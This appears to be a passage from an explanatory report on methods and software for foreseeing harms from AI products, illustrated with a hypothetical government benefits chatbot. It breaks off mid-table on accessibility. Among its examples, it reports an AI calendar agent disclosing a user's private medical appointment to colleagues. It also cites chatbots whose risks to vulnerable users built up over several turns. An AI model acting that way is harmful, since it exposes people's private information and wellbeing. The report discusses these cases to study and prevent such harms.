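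Participants may also want opposite things. Some claimants will want the assistant to save conversations so they can prove what it told them, while others will want it to save nothing because a partner might read them. A majority vote among twelve people would leave one of those groups unprotected, so the team has to find a design that works for both.

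## Tracing a harm from a design choice to a person

The agency's table lists people and the harms they could suffer, but not how those harms would come about. To find which design choices to change, the team has to trace each serious harm back through the product. Safety engineers have done this kind of analysis since the 1940s, at first for military equipment and later for spacecraft, airliners and nuclear power stations. Researchers have recently applied two safety engineering methods to AI products. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a part or step that could fail and follows the consequences. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with a loss and works back to the decisions that could lead to it.

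### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA begins with a list of everything the product has to do. For each function, the team writes down the ways it could fail, called failure modes. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives the example of a bearing cracking in a machine. In the benefits assistant, the function "give the appeal deadline" could fail by producing the wrong date.

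In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used the method on tools that generate pictures from written descriptions. They looked for functions that might fail completely, work only partly, do too much, get worse over time or do something unintended. In the deadline example, such failures could include an assistant that gives no date, covers only one of a person's two benefits, invents an extension, or keeps quoting the old date after the law has changed.

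Next, the team records the effect of each failure, its cause and any control that could prevent or reveal it. It then scores how bad the effect is (severity), how likely the cause is (occurrence) and how hard the failure is to notice (detection), each from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000, and starts with the failures that have the highest numbers.

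The agency's analysis might include these three rows, with invented scores:

| Function | Failure | Effect | Cause | Current control | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the appeal deadline | Gives the wrong date | The claimant appeals too late and loses money | An old page is still in the store of guidance | A link to the official page | 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 |
| Save conversations | Shows one to somebody else | An abusive partner learns that she plans to leave | The account stays open on a shared tablet | A password at sign-in | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 |
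| Read answers aloud | Mispronounces a benefit's name | The listener is briefly confused | The voice software doesn't know the name | Staff listen to samples | 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 |

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The wrong deadline scores far higher than the saved conversation, although the saved conversation could get someone killed. Multiplying severity by likelihood lets a low likelihood cancel out a high severity. It even gives the harm from the abusive partner the same score as a mispronounced word.

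Rismani and colleagues' own table has the same problem. If nobody filtered sensitive data out of the training set, the tool might reproduce that data in its pictures. This failure got the maximum severity of 10 but a risk priority number of only 80, lower than the 112 for a filter that removed too much and left too little data to train on.

The scores are ranks rather than measurements. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, and an occurrence of 4 might be a hundred times as frequent as an occurrence of 2. The product of three such ranks has no clear meaning, and it can change a lot when people disagree slightly. An adviser might argue that the saved conversation should get a 3 for occurrence and a 9 for detection, because the agency can't see who is holding the tablet. Its score would rise from 100 to 270, putting it at the top of the list.

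Teams also use the scales differently, so a score from one team means little to another. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospital care, lists studies that set the cutoff for a high-risk failure at 65, 150 and 212.5. Mistakes in calculating a drug dose scored 60 in one study, 115 in another and 234 in a third.

One remedy is to give severity more weight. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a variant of FMEA that ranks failures by how critical they are, usually judged from severity and probability. In its example, a catastrophic but unlikely failure still counts as extremely critical. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email. It still multiplies three numbers, but any failure at the two highest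 severity levels triggers human review. The agency could sort its rows by severity and use the other scores only to break ties, which would put the saved conversation first regardless of how likely it was rated.

### System-theoretic process analysis

FMEA is awkward to use for harms in which nothing breaks. The agency had to enter the saved conversation as a failure, even though the assistant would have been working as its designers intended when it saved conversations and showed them to whoever was signed in.

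Nancy Leveson proposed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s, as software was making systems too complex to analyse one component at a time. Accidents could arise from how parts interacted, even when each part worked as designed. STPA, which Leveson later developed with John Thomas, has four steps.

First, the team lists losses and hazards. A loss is damage to something a person or group values, such as a claimant's income. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. For the agency, one hazard would be the assistant giving a deadline that doesn't apply to the person asking.

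The second step is to draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback comes back. Engineers usually draw this as boxes, with arrows pointing down for control and up for feedback, but a table can hold the same information:

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy team | The store of guidance | Adds, changes and removes pages | None on what the assistant tells people |
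| Product team | The assistant | Writes its instructions and sets its filters | Test results and user ratings |
| Assistant | What the claimant believes about the deadline | Gives a date and a link | The claimant's next question |
| Appeals office | Appeals | Accepts or rejects each one | The date on which each appeal arrived |

The assistant is listed as a controller even though claimants can ignore it, because they could lose that freedom. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the same difficulty in classifying software that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The warning is only advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to use it, the software partly controls them. The agency's assistant would likewise gain control over claimants if the telephone line closed and they had nowhere else to check a date.

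In the third step, the team takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts. Suppose parliament shortens the appeal period for housing benefit and the policy team has to change the page:

- **It doesn't act.** The old deadline stays in the store.
- **It acts wrongly.** It applies the new deadline to every benefit.
- **It acts at the wrong time.** It changes the page a week after the law takes effect.
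- **It stops too soon or continues too long.** It changes the English page and never gets to the translations.

The final step is to work out why someone would do any of these things. The policy team might not know that the assistant uses its page, or might assume that the store updates itself. Nothing would correct that belief. The appeals office would see more late appeals but has no reason to tell the policy team, and the product team would see only good ratings from people who didn't yet know that the date was wrong. An analysis of the assistant alone would be unlikely to reveal that the policy team needs reports from the appeals office.

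The saved conversation needs no special treatment in STPA. Saving is a control action, and it's unsafe when somebody else can open the account.

### Early trials on generative AI

The two studies by Rismani and co-authors did much to bring these methods to generative products, though other researchers had already suggested using them on AI. For the 2023 study, the team held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who built, evaluated or managed text-to-image models. It then examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and using the finished tool to plan a film. The lead author did an FMEA and an STPA for each stage, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, so all six would have taken 60 to 72 hours, plus the time spent gathering information.

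At the three stages, the FMEAs found 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, and the STPAs found 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. Twelve of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications. In one of these, a filter for non-English text also removed new English words, many of which start in marginalised groups. The tool might then fail to recognise words used by artists from those groups. The researchers hadn't seen this failure discussed elsewhere.

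Both methods found the problem with new words, but only STPA found communication problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might send its filtering rules to the product team too late to be used. The FMEA missed this because it followed the steps in processing the data, which don't include communication between teams. However, STPA didn't produce scores for ranking which problems to fix first. Neither analysis looked inside the model, because the researchers found its architecture hard to break into parts or draw as a control structure.

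The 2024 study tried STPA alone on three systems: the sepsis warning, software that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image tools again. The lead author met one of the insulin software's developers and another researcher every month for eight months, but relied mainly on a published paper for the sepsis system. For the sepsis training data, the analysis identified five hazards and nine unsafe control actions. One hazard was that the hospital records might include signs of doctors' suspicions, such as a test a doctor ordered because a baby looked ill. Software trained on those records could learn to detect a doctor's suspicion instead of the beginnings of an infection, and its warning would then come too late to be useful.

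From these cases, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon wrote a guideline called PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. Teams using it follow STPA's four steps but consider losses such as privacy and creativity as well as injury and damage. They also consider how retraining or updates can change an AI system's abilities while the safeguards stay the same, a cause that ordinary STPA rarely covers.

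These studies show that the methods can identify plausible hazards in AI products, including some the researchers hadn't seen in earlier work. They don't show that the lists were complete, or that a team using the methods would release a safer product. The 2023 team checked its results mainly against existing literature, and none of its members had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Artists and developers supplied information but didn't take part in the analysis.

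### Fault trees and bow-ties

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works backwards through its causes. For a claimant to miss an appeal because of the assistant, the assistant must give a wrong date and the claimant must act on it without checking. Both are needed, so their branches join at a point marked "and". The wrong date could come from an old page, a model that misreads the right page, or speech recognition that mistakes one benefit for another. Any one of these is enough, so their branches join at a point marked "or".

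The tree also shows how to combine probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old page causes a wrong date in 1.5% of conversations about appeals, a misreading in 1% and a mishearing in 0.5%. If no conversation has more than one of these faults, the chance of a wrong date is the sum of their rates, 3%. At the "and", the team multiplies that by the share of people who act on a wrong date without checking.

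A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team marks controls on the lines that connect them. If the event is the assistant giving someone a wrong deadline, an expiry date on each guidance page would go on the left, because it makes the error less likely. A rule that lets people appeal late if the assistant misled them would go on the right, because it limits the damage. Teams that concentrate on accuracy can easily leave the right side almost empty.

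The diagram does not help a team choose which event to put in the middle. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents and had each draw a bow-tie for a risk that their team had tried to reduce. The developers prioritized risks to the agent's performance, its adoption by users or the needs of clients. They thought less about wider effects such as lost jobs and harm to users' privacy. Fifteen also said they had limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their role.

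All the developers worked for one company, but the same pattern would not be surprising at others. The agency's developers should therefore take their central events from the table of people and harms, so that they also draw a bow-tie diagram for the abusive partner.

### Following the wrong deadline to the people it harms

With numbers attached, a pathway can show who gets hurt as well as how. All the figures here are invented. Suppose 1,000 people ask the assistant when they must appeal. It gives 3% of them, or 30 people, the wrong date. Of those 30, 40% act on it without checking:

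1,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 12 people harmed

The calculation counts everyone who acts on a wrong date as harmed, but someone whose date was a few days too early might just hurry, while someone told the deadline had already passed might give up.

Most people who do check use the link to the official page. Now suppose that the designers put this link in a panel that opens when the user hovers a mouse over the answer, and that screen readers can't reach it. Of the 1,000 people, 100 use screen readers. The assistant gives them wrong dates at the same rate as everyone else, but 80% of those who get one act on it unchecked:

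| Group | People | Wrong dates (3%) | Act without checking | Harmed | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | 900 | 27 | 40% | 10.8 | 1.2% |
| Screen-reader users | 100 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 30 | 44% | 13.2 | 1.32% |

Screen-reader users suffer the harm at twice the rate of other users, making up 10% of the people who ask but 18% of those harmed. The total rises only from 12 to 13.2, so a team watching the overall rate could easily dismiss the increase as chance. Testing the assistant's answers would not reveal the disparity either, because the model treats both groups identically and the disparity comes from where a designer put a link.

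The team can also use the pathway to compare changes. Halving the number of wrong dates would cut the total to 6.6 per 1,000, but screen-reader users would still face twice the risk of other users. Making the link work for them would prevent harm to only 1.2 people per 1,000, but would remove that difference in risk. The agency should do both, and fixing the link is probably quicker.

### Chatbots and agents since 2025

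Recent work has moved from image tools to products more like the benefits assistant. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied STPA to a chatbot that recommends walking trails, which they chose because it seemed harmless. With help from a language model, they listed 20 kinds of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then merged the hazards into 50. One hazard was that the chatbot might send people to ecologically fragile areas or out in dangerous conditions.

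They designed safeguards for three of the hazards, then used STPA to look for faults in the safeguards. For instance, they had proposed a dashboard showing how well the chatbot was working, to address a lack of monitoring. They found that an operator might not look at it, or might stop after too many false alarms. They therefore added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false ones and a monthly meeting with the operator.

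*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a person's calendar and can read events, change them and send emails. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the other attendees, mentioning the appointment as the reason. A component-by-component analysis could easily miss this harm, because the calendar and the email tool both worked properly and the harm came from passing information from one to the other.

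Doshi et al. try to foresee this harm by listing everyone affected, including the user's colleagues, and what each person values. They turn each value into a possible loss and look for behaviour that would cause it. In this case, they require emails to leave out private reasons unless the user agrees to include them. They checked rules based on this requirement in a mathematical model of the agent, but hadn't yet built them into a working agent.

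*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also proposes a version of FMEA that counts human and organisational conditions among the causes of failure. These conditions include unclear routes for passing on a problem and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). In the agency's case, an adviser might repeat the assistant's wrong deadline to a caller who had rung to check it, and the caller would hear the same mistake from two sources.

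These are mostly demonstrations by people who favour the methods, so they offer little evidence on how well an ordinary product team would do. Hong and colleagues admit that their analysis quickly became unmanageable without software and could feel like bureaucratic paperwork. PHASE avoids this by recommending four to six losses, and never more than ten, with only three or four controllers and controlled processes in the first diagram. A short list makes the work feasible but is likely to leave out the people with the least influence. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists covering everyone affected as an open issue. The agency could apply the limit on losses separately to each row of its table, so that claimants' losses don't crowd out their children's.

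### Where the methods break down

The probabilities are often guesses. In the deadline example, the assistant's error rate might be anywhere from 1% to 6%, and the share of people who act without checking the answer might be from 20% to 60%. The number harmed would then be between 2 and 36 per 1,000. Testing can narrow the range for the error rate, but how people respond is harder to learn before launch.

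Experience with similar products doesn't yet fill the gap. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that little data exists on real agent failures, partly because companies fear for their reputations. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of 21 such chatbots, found almost no systematic monitoring of harm to users. Incident archives can suggest what might go wrong, but Li and Bickersteth point out that public reports don't let them examine a system's individual components. The reports also leave out conversations in which nothing went wrong, so a team can't calculate a failure rate from them.

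A pathway with bad numbers can still be useful. The team doesn't need an exact probability to see that screen-reader users can't reach the link, and the 2-to-1 difference in harm holds at any error rate if both groups get the same number of wrong dates. STPA needs no probabilities. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects other strategies that don't depend on them, such as designing a product to fail safely. For example, an assistant could give no date when its source page has expired. The danger of including bad numbers is that someone later quotes "13.2 people" as a finding.

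Slow harms are also difficult to trace because there may be no single step that fails. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated users who had various psychiatric vulnerabilities. Risks to mental health were common and typically built up over several turns. A team that ran an FMEA on one reply at a time could pass every reply and miss the harm. The benefits assistant might cause similar harm by sending a discouraged claimant to one accurate page after another until she gave up. The team would be more likely to notice this if it treated the whole conversation as the function in the FMEA, or used STPA's prompt about actions that continue too long.

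Changes across a whole society are even harder to trace. An FMEA can find the first step, as Rismani and colleagues did with the filter that removed new words, but it can't show how a language or a profession will develop over ten years. STPA describes relationships as control and feedback, which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge is a poor fit for social influence and shared decisions. If claimants gradually stopped helping one another with forms because they all had the assistant, no one would have taken the kind of unsafe control action that STPA looks for.

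The results also depend on who does the analysis. Someone who has never used a screen reader might draw the deadline pathway without noticing the link. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. The agency could compare diagrams the same way as its tables of harms, and include one drawn by a blind claimant.

Both methods are hardest to apply to general-purpose products, because they need a description of what the product is for. The maker of a chatbot that will discuss anything can't list all its functions or everyone its answers might affect. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task because it's hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent with a very wide scope. For text-to-image tools, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, so they studied the making of one storyboard.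 This made the analysis workable but left out everything else people do with the tools.

The benefits agency is better placed than its supplier to trace harms, since it has chosen a narrow task and knows roughly who will use the assistant. But claimants will also mention debts, evictions and thoughts of suicide. The agency's analysis therefore has to treat responding to questions the assistant wasn't built to answer as one of the assistant's functions.

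## Software that helps teams foresee harms

Listing harms and tracing them by hand is slow, and the results depend on who does the work. Since 2023, researchers have built software to help. In most of these tools, a team describes its product, and a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) suggests who might be hurt and how. Some tools also search archives for past incidents involving similar products. The team then keeps, edits or deletes the suggestions.

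### The first tools: AHA! and Farsight

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) automates a table much like the agency's. The team enters a short description of the product and a list of ways it could go wrong, such as rejecting someone it should have accepted. GPT-3, an early language model, suggests who could be affected. The software then turns each combination of person and problem into an unfinished story. For example, you apply for a job and the system wrongly judges you unqualified. Paid online workers and GPT-3 separately complete the stories by explaining how you might be harmed.

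Together, 98 workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 examples for five imagined systems, and the researchers judged only 7% of them meaningless. The combined examples covered more kinds of harm than either source did alone. For software that monitors employees' messages, the workers' examples covered an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3's covered 14.1, and the combined list covered 19.2. All nine responsible AI professionals whom the researchers interviewed saw sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress on content moderators. Some worried, though, that sifting through so many suggestions would be demanding.

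*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a similar tool built into the software people use to write instructions for a language model. It compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database and shows a more prominent warning if many of them are similar. Clicking the warning opens the related reports and a list of possible uses, including misuses. The user can then build a tree that links each use to the people it affects, and those people to possible harms.

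Ten Google employees helped with the design. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about harm when writing instructions. Another 42 employees took part in the evaluation. Each used the full tool, a simpler version without the tree, or a document that combined Microsoft's harm modelling questions with Shelby and colleagues' categories. They also listed harms without help before and after. On average, people who had used the full tool listed 2.42 more harms the second time, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, while those who had used the document did not improve.

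Seven raters judged the harms on the later lists to be, on average, no more likely or severe than those on the earlier ones. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For example, one participant had suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this harm at 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

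Later tools have specialised. *Privy* (2025) adapts Farsight's workflow to privacy, and *ECHO* (2025) asks people and a language model what harms could follow from different kinds of bias.

### AI LEGO: reviewing a plan before anyone builds it

Designers and product managers often know a product's users best, but they can't find the dangers in a technical plan they don't understand. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) addressed this communication problem in *AI LEGO*. They first consulted four developers, two product managers and two designers. All eight preferred a plan divided into stages to a plain written description.

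In AI LEGO, a developer builds the plan from blocks on a shared canvas. Each of the eight types of block covers one stage of development, from defining the problem to collecting feedback, and comes with a question. The question on the data block is where the data comes from and how the team will prepare it.

A designer or product manager then opens each block and answers a question from a checklist. For data, the question is whether there could be bias, privacy concerns or other ethical problems. The software attaches the answer to the block, so the developer can see which decision it concerns.

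The reviewer can also create simulated personas by describing people the product might affect or by having GPT-4 invent them. The software gives GPT-4 a persona and the plan, and asks it for that person's concerns about how the product could harm them. The reviewer decides whether any of these concerns reflect a real fault in the plan.

Suppose the benefits agency's developer writes that the assistant will use guidance pages copied once a month. A simulated claimant with an appeal due next week might worry about being given an outdated deadline. That could prompt the reviewer to ask what happens if the law changes between copies.

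Wu and colleagues tested the tool with 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer in each team wrote three plans, and the other two members reviewed them in separate sessions, with about 15 minutes for each plan. The products came from real incidents and included software for detecting gunshots, screening CVs and allocating vaccines. Each team used the full tool for one plan, a version without personas for another, and a shared Google document with Microsoft's harm modelling table for the third.

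Reviewers found an average of 5.6 problematic design choices with the full tool and 1.9 with the shared document. Wu and colleagues also report that the resulting harms were 15% more likely to occur, but this figure is based on ratings on a four-point scale, not measured probabilities. The median rating was 3 with both methods, and severity didn't differ significantly.

Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool had produced them. Their first ratings had a kappa of 0.30 for severity and 0.53 for likelihood, and they settled the differences by discussion. Some of the scores in their grading guide are hard to defend. It gives the maximum severity of 4 to an image generator that can't make what particular customers need, such as a company logo, but only 1 to a leak of personal information from a credit assessment tool.

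Eight of the 12 reviewers credited mainly the personas with helping them find harms. But the likelihood ratings with and without personas didn't differ significantly, so the personas may not have made the harms any more realistic.

### RiskLens: learning from similar incidents

RiskLens helps a team work out which past failures could happen again in its own product. For *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public archive of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. The user picks one of these products or describes a new one.

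A language model, GPT-4o, labels each product and incident on eight features: the type of technology, model class, application domain, deployment setting, scale, target users, way of interacting and type of output. RiskLens then scores how relevant each incident is to the product:

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and incident have the same label for that feature, and 0 if they don't. Each β is a weight learned in training. The term s is the similarity between the two written descriptions, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the incidents.

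Suppose the archive contains two incidents that might interest the benefits agency. In one, a shop's chatbot invented a refund policy. In the other, a government formula wrongly cut disabled people's care, as in Arkansas. The chatbot might match the benefits assistant on technology, model class, output and way of interacting, which under the published weights gives 1.178 + 0.632 + 0.762 + 0.489 = 3.061. The care formula might match only on application domain and target users, which gives 1.058 + 0.650 = 1.708. RiskLens would rank the chatbot higher, and the weight on text similarity is too small to reverse the order, even though the agency would learn more about how people lose support from the care formula incident.

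The user sees the five highest-ranked incidents with their sources and the features they share with the product. A language model describes a scenario in which something similar happens to the product, rates likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggests mitigations. The user can change the ratings.

RiskLens learned its weights from GPT-4o's ratings of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. GPT-4o scored each pair from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including factual accuracy and contextual relevance. The researchers averaged the scores, converted them to a scale from 0 to 1 and trained RiskLens to predict them. The weights therefore reflect GPT-4o's relevance ratings rather than which failures recur. One criterion was whether the application domains matched, which probably helps explain why that feature received the second-largest weight.

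GPT-4o also judged RiskLens's top five incidents against five from a baseline that used only text similarity, for 50 products that weren't in RiskLens's training data. GPT-4o wasn't told which method had chosen which incident. It picked RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and in 85.3% of comparisons on a sample of newer products.

One comparison that RiskLens lost resembles the agency's example. The product was a business intelligence platform that helps companies act quickly. The baseline selected an incident in which an insurer's software denied people care, while RiskLens selected one about ChatGPT using conversations as training data without clear consent. GPT-4o preferred the insurance incident because it involved automated decisions with serious consequences.

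To check GPT-4o's judgements, one researcher judged 50 of the comparisons and another reviewed the answers. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of the comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. This is much higher than the agreement among Farsight's raters, but both researchers had helped create RiskLens. Independent judges with experience of the products would provide a stronger test.

The researchers also tested RiskLens with 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers who had used AI. Each participant drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used the tool, and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and confidence. The study had no control group, so another hour of thinking without the tool might have raised the ratings as much.

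Their criticisms were more informative. One participant pointed out that an incident about missing consent might not apply to a company that already had consent. Others wanted the tool to consider vulnerable users or the laws of a particular country. Tang and colleagues used such comments to add 13 features. Three describe the data involved, and two describe how the harm spreads. The rest cover the country, its regulations, vulnerable groups, the kind of harm, how the failure happened, existing safeguards, and the cost and feasibility of a mitigation.

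The new features could change the agency's results. Suppose the care formula also matches the assistant on the kind of harm and the vulnerable groups affected. With the retrained weights, the care formula's matches would add up to 2.046, while those of the shop's chatbot would fall to 1.785.

In a new round of comparisons with the same baseline, GPT-4o chose the expanded version 224 times out of 245, or 91.4%. The researchers had also changed the judging criteria, so the rise from 86.2% doesn't show how much the new features helped. The new criteria included local law and affected groups, which the new features also measure. The human check had covered only the original criteria.

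A current language model that reads the whole archive might be a better baseline. Tang and colleagues say the archive was too long for the model available when they designed RiskLens, but many newer models can read far more text at once.

No ranking method can find an incident that nobody reported. Lost benefits hardly appeared in Li and Bickersteth's incidents, so the agency may find few close precedents. Farsight has a similar weakness. Its warning depends on how many reports resemble the instructions, so a warning may be absent only because journalists haven't covered the problem.

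### Finding more harms is not preventing more harm

None of the four main studies followed a product to launch. The AHA! study ended with interviews, and the Farsight study ended with lists that people made in the same session. In the AI LEGO study, developers never revised their plans in response to the reviewers' comments. RiskLens users revised their own diagrams, but nobody built anything from them. The evidence for the older paper-based methods is not much better. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), which tested three assessment forms with students, noted that such forms had received little empirical evaluation.

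The number of harms a team lists is a poor measure of how many it prevents. Wu and colleagues' examples of what reviewers found include both an innocent person identified as a gunman and a feedback form with only thumbs up and thumbs down. If software adds 20 minor problems to the agency's table, the team might fix those and never address the risk of an abusive partner reading saved conversations.

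Longer lists can still help a team act. One professional in the AHA! study wanted to use the list to convince colleagues to take the risks seriously, and another wanted to use it to ask executives for a bigger legal budget. Some Farsight users began thinking of ways to reduce harms without being asked, such as letting people appeal if software removed their posts. One user said they would reconsider whether to continue with the feature.

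Other Farsight users felt anxious or overwhelmed because the tool showed them problems without suggesting what to do. One warned that such lists could use up people's "empathy quota." The researchers later added links to safety resources. Buçinca and colleagues defend separating the search for harms from the search for solutions, since people who start solving problems too early may stop looking for others. That makes sense for a single meeting, but someone still has to arrange another one to work on solutions.

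The results may also be better than an ordinary team would get. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* that people who volunteer to test responsible AI tools are more likely to care about the subject already. The researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology company, where most data scientists ignored the assessment templates. One team filled them in afterwards just to show clients that it had complied.

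A convincing trial would give a tool to a random half of a company's teams, then compare them with the other half on the design changes they made before launch and the harm their products caused afterwards. The agency has only one product, so it can't run that trial, but it could record which of the tool's suggestions were new to the team and which led to a change.

### Generic suggestions

Language models often suggest harms that could apply to almost any product. Some of the incidents that Farsight showed users working on a maths tutor were general articles about chatbots making things up. In an example from AI LEGO's documentation, a simulated recruitment manager responds to a plan for screening CVs with concerns about accuracy, differences between jobs, bias and privacy, which would apply to most hiring software.

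One remedy is to ask the model for more detail. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool for the online whiteboard Miro that prompts the model for one risk at a time and requires it to explain how the harm would happen. The instructions give "Creates bias in the system" as an example of a bad answer, and software rating CVs from people with non-English names as lower quality as an example of a good one.

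Nahar and colleagues instead generate short stories about surprising and severe harms. In one, software schedules lift repairs according to use and keeps postponing work on an accessible lift that only one employee needs. The lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours. In a study with 29 practitioners, people who read these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

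These stories seem a good way to get a bored team's attention, but how surprising a story is makes a poor guide to how likely the harm is. A story about a claimant who misses a deadline because of an outdated page is dull, but that may be the harm the agency most needs to prevent.

Some Farsight users defended even far-fetched suggestions because they led to better ideas. The models in these studies are much less capable than those available in late 2026. Newer models will probably give more specific answers, but those answers can still be wrong, and being specific may make them more persuasive.

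### Anchoring on the tool's list

A team that reads the software's suggestions first may anchor on them, judging the listed harms without looking for others. Farsight users often worked this way, trying to understand each suggestion and decide whether it was plausible.

The harms missing from the list depend on how the tool works. AHA! starts with errors, so it would be unlikely to suggest the saved conversation, which harms someone even though the assistant works as intended. The wording of the prompts also affects which harms appear. When Buçinca and colleagues mentioned financial strain in the stories about hiring and loans, they got more examples of people losing money or opportunities. GPT-3 also produced fewer examples of demeaning portrayals of groups than the online workers did.

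Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check, after the team has made its own list. One professional they interviewed worried that staff would otherwise copy and paste the results without learning to think about harm themselves. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues similarly argue that design tools should introduce "productive friction" instead of automating everything.

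Others in the AHA! study thought that teams with no training needed suggestions to get started. Farsight's results partly support this view, since its users found more harms on their own after using it. However, the researchers tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted. None of the four main studies compared teams that saw suggestions first with teams that saw them later.

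It would be safer for the agency to start without the software. Staff and claimants will already be filling in separate copies of the table, and the tool could fill in a third. The team could then see what each copy had left out.

### Simulated people and stereotypes

A simulated persona reflects what a model has learned to associate with a description. If the agency asks for a blind claimant, it may get a persona that talks only about screen readers, when a real blind claimant might be more worried about a partner reading her messages. Buçinca and colleagues warn that language models can stereotype groups or leave out their experiences. They add that online workers, who are disproportionately young and white, also overlook some harms.

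AI LEGO instructs GPT-4 to express concerns, so it will probably produce some even for a harmless plan. Reviewers can't treat a persona's objection as evidence that a real person would object. Wu and colleagues didn't compare the personas' concerns with those of actual job applicants, patients or residents, and some participants doubted that the personas captured the complexity of real experience.

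Wu and colleagues reply that the personas are a starting point, not a substitute for involving real people. The reviewer, not the model, decides what counts as a harm. Participants found the personas most helpful when working alone or on an unfamiliar kind of product. The agency could use a simulated claimant to draft questions for real claimants, but it shouldn't remove a harm from its table because it is missing from the persona's responses.

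## Barriers that stop disabled people from using a chatbot

A blind claimant might find within a minute that the Send button has no label, but tests with a simulated claimant will miss this because the simulation never uses the interface. Suppose the real claimant asks the benefits assistant when she must appeal. The answer appears on the screen, but her screen reader doesn't read it out. She assumes that the assistant is broken and rings the agency, but the queue is long, so she gives up and misses the deadline.

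The assistant's answer was correct, so a team that tests only answers would count this conversation as a success. If she couldn't open the chat, there would be no conversation to count, and the team might conclude from the usage figures that blind people had little interest in the assistant. The agency should therefore treat exclusion as a harm and trace how each barrier leads to it.

Small barriers add up when a task has several steps. To get an answer, a screen-reader user has to open the chat, enter a question, hear the reply and reach the official page. If 90% of the users who reach each step get past it (an invented figure), only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, complete all four.

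### Barriers in the interface

The main technical standard is W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2. Its testable requirements, called success criteria, are grouped into levels A, AA and AAA. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (Amado-Salvatierra, 2026) reports that most institutions' policies require level AA, which includes everything at level A.

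Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025), in *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*, examined 106 working chatbots and found at least one critical accessibility problem in more than 80% of them. The chatbots still averaged 87.4 out of 100 for accessibility on Lighthouse, Google's automated checker, so a chatbot can score well and have a fault that stops someone from using it. No disabled people took part in the study, so it doesn't show how many people these faults prevented from getting an answer.

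People who can't use a mouse often move through a page with the Tab key, and the item they have reached has the "keyboard focus". *Third-Party Chatbots and Accessibility* (Deacon, 2026) lists the four most common failures in audits of chat windows: a chat button that the keyboard can't open, focus that gets stuck, controls without labels, and replies that the screen reader never announces. The table lists other common barriers.

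| Barrier | WCAG 2.2 criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The keyboard can't open the chat | 2.1.1 Keyboard (A) | Tab to the chat button from the top of the page and press Enter, then reload and try Space |
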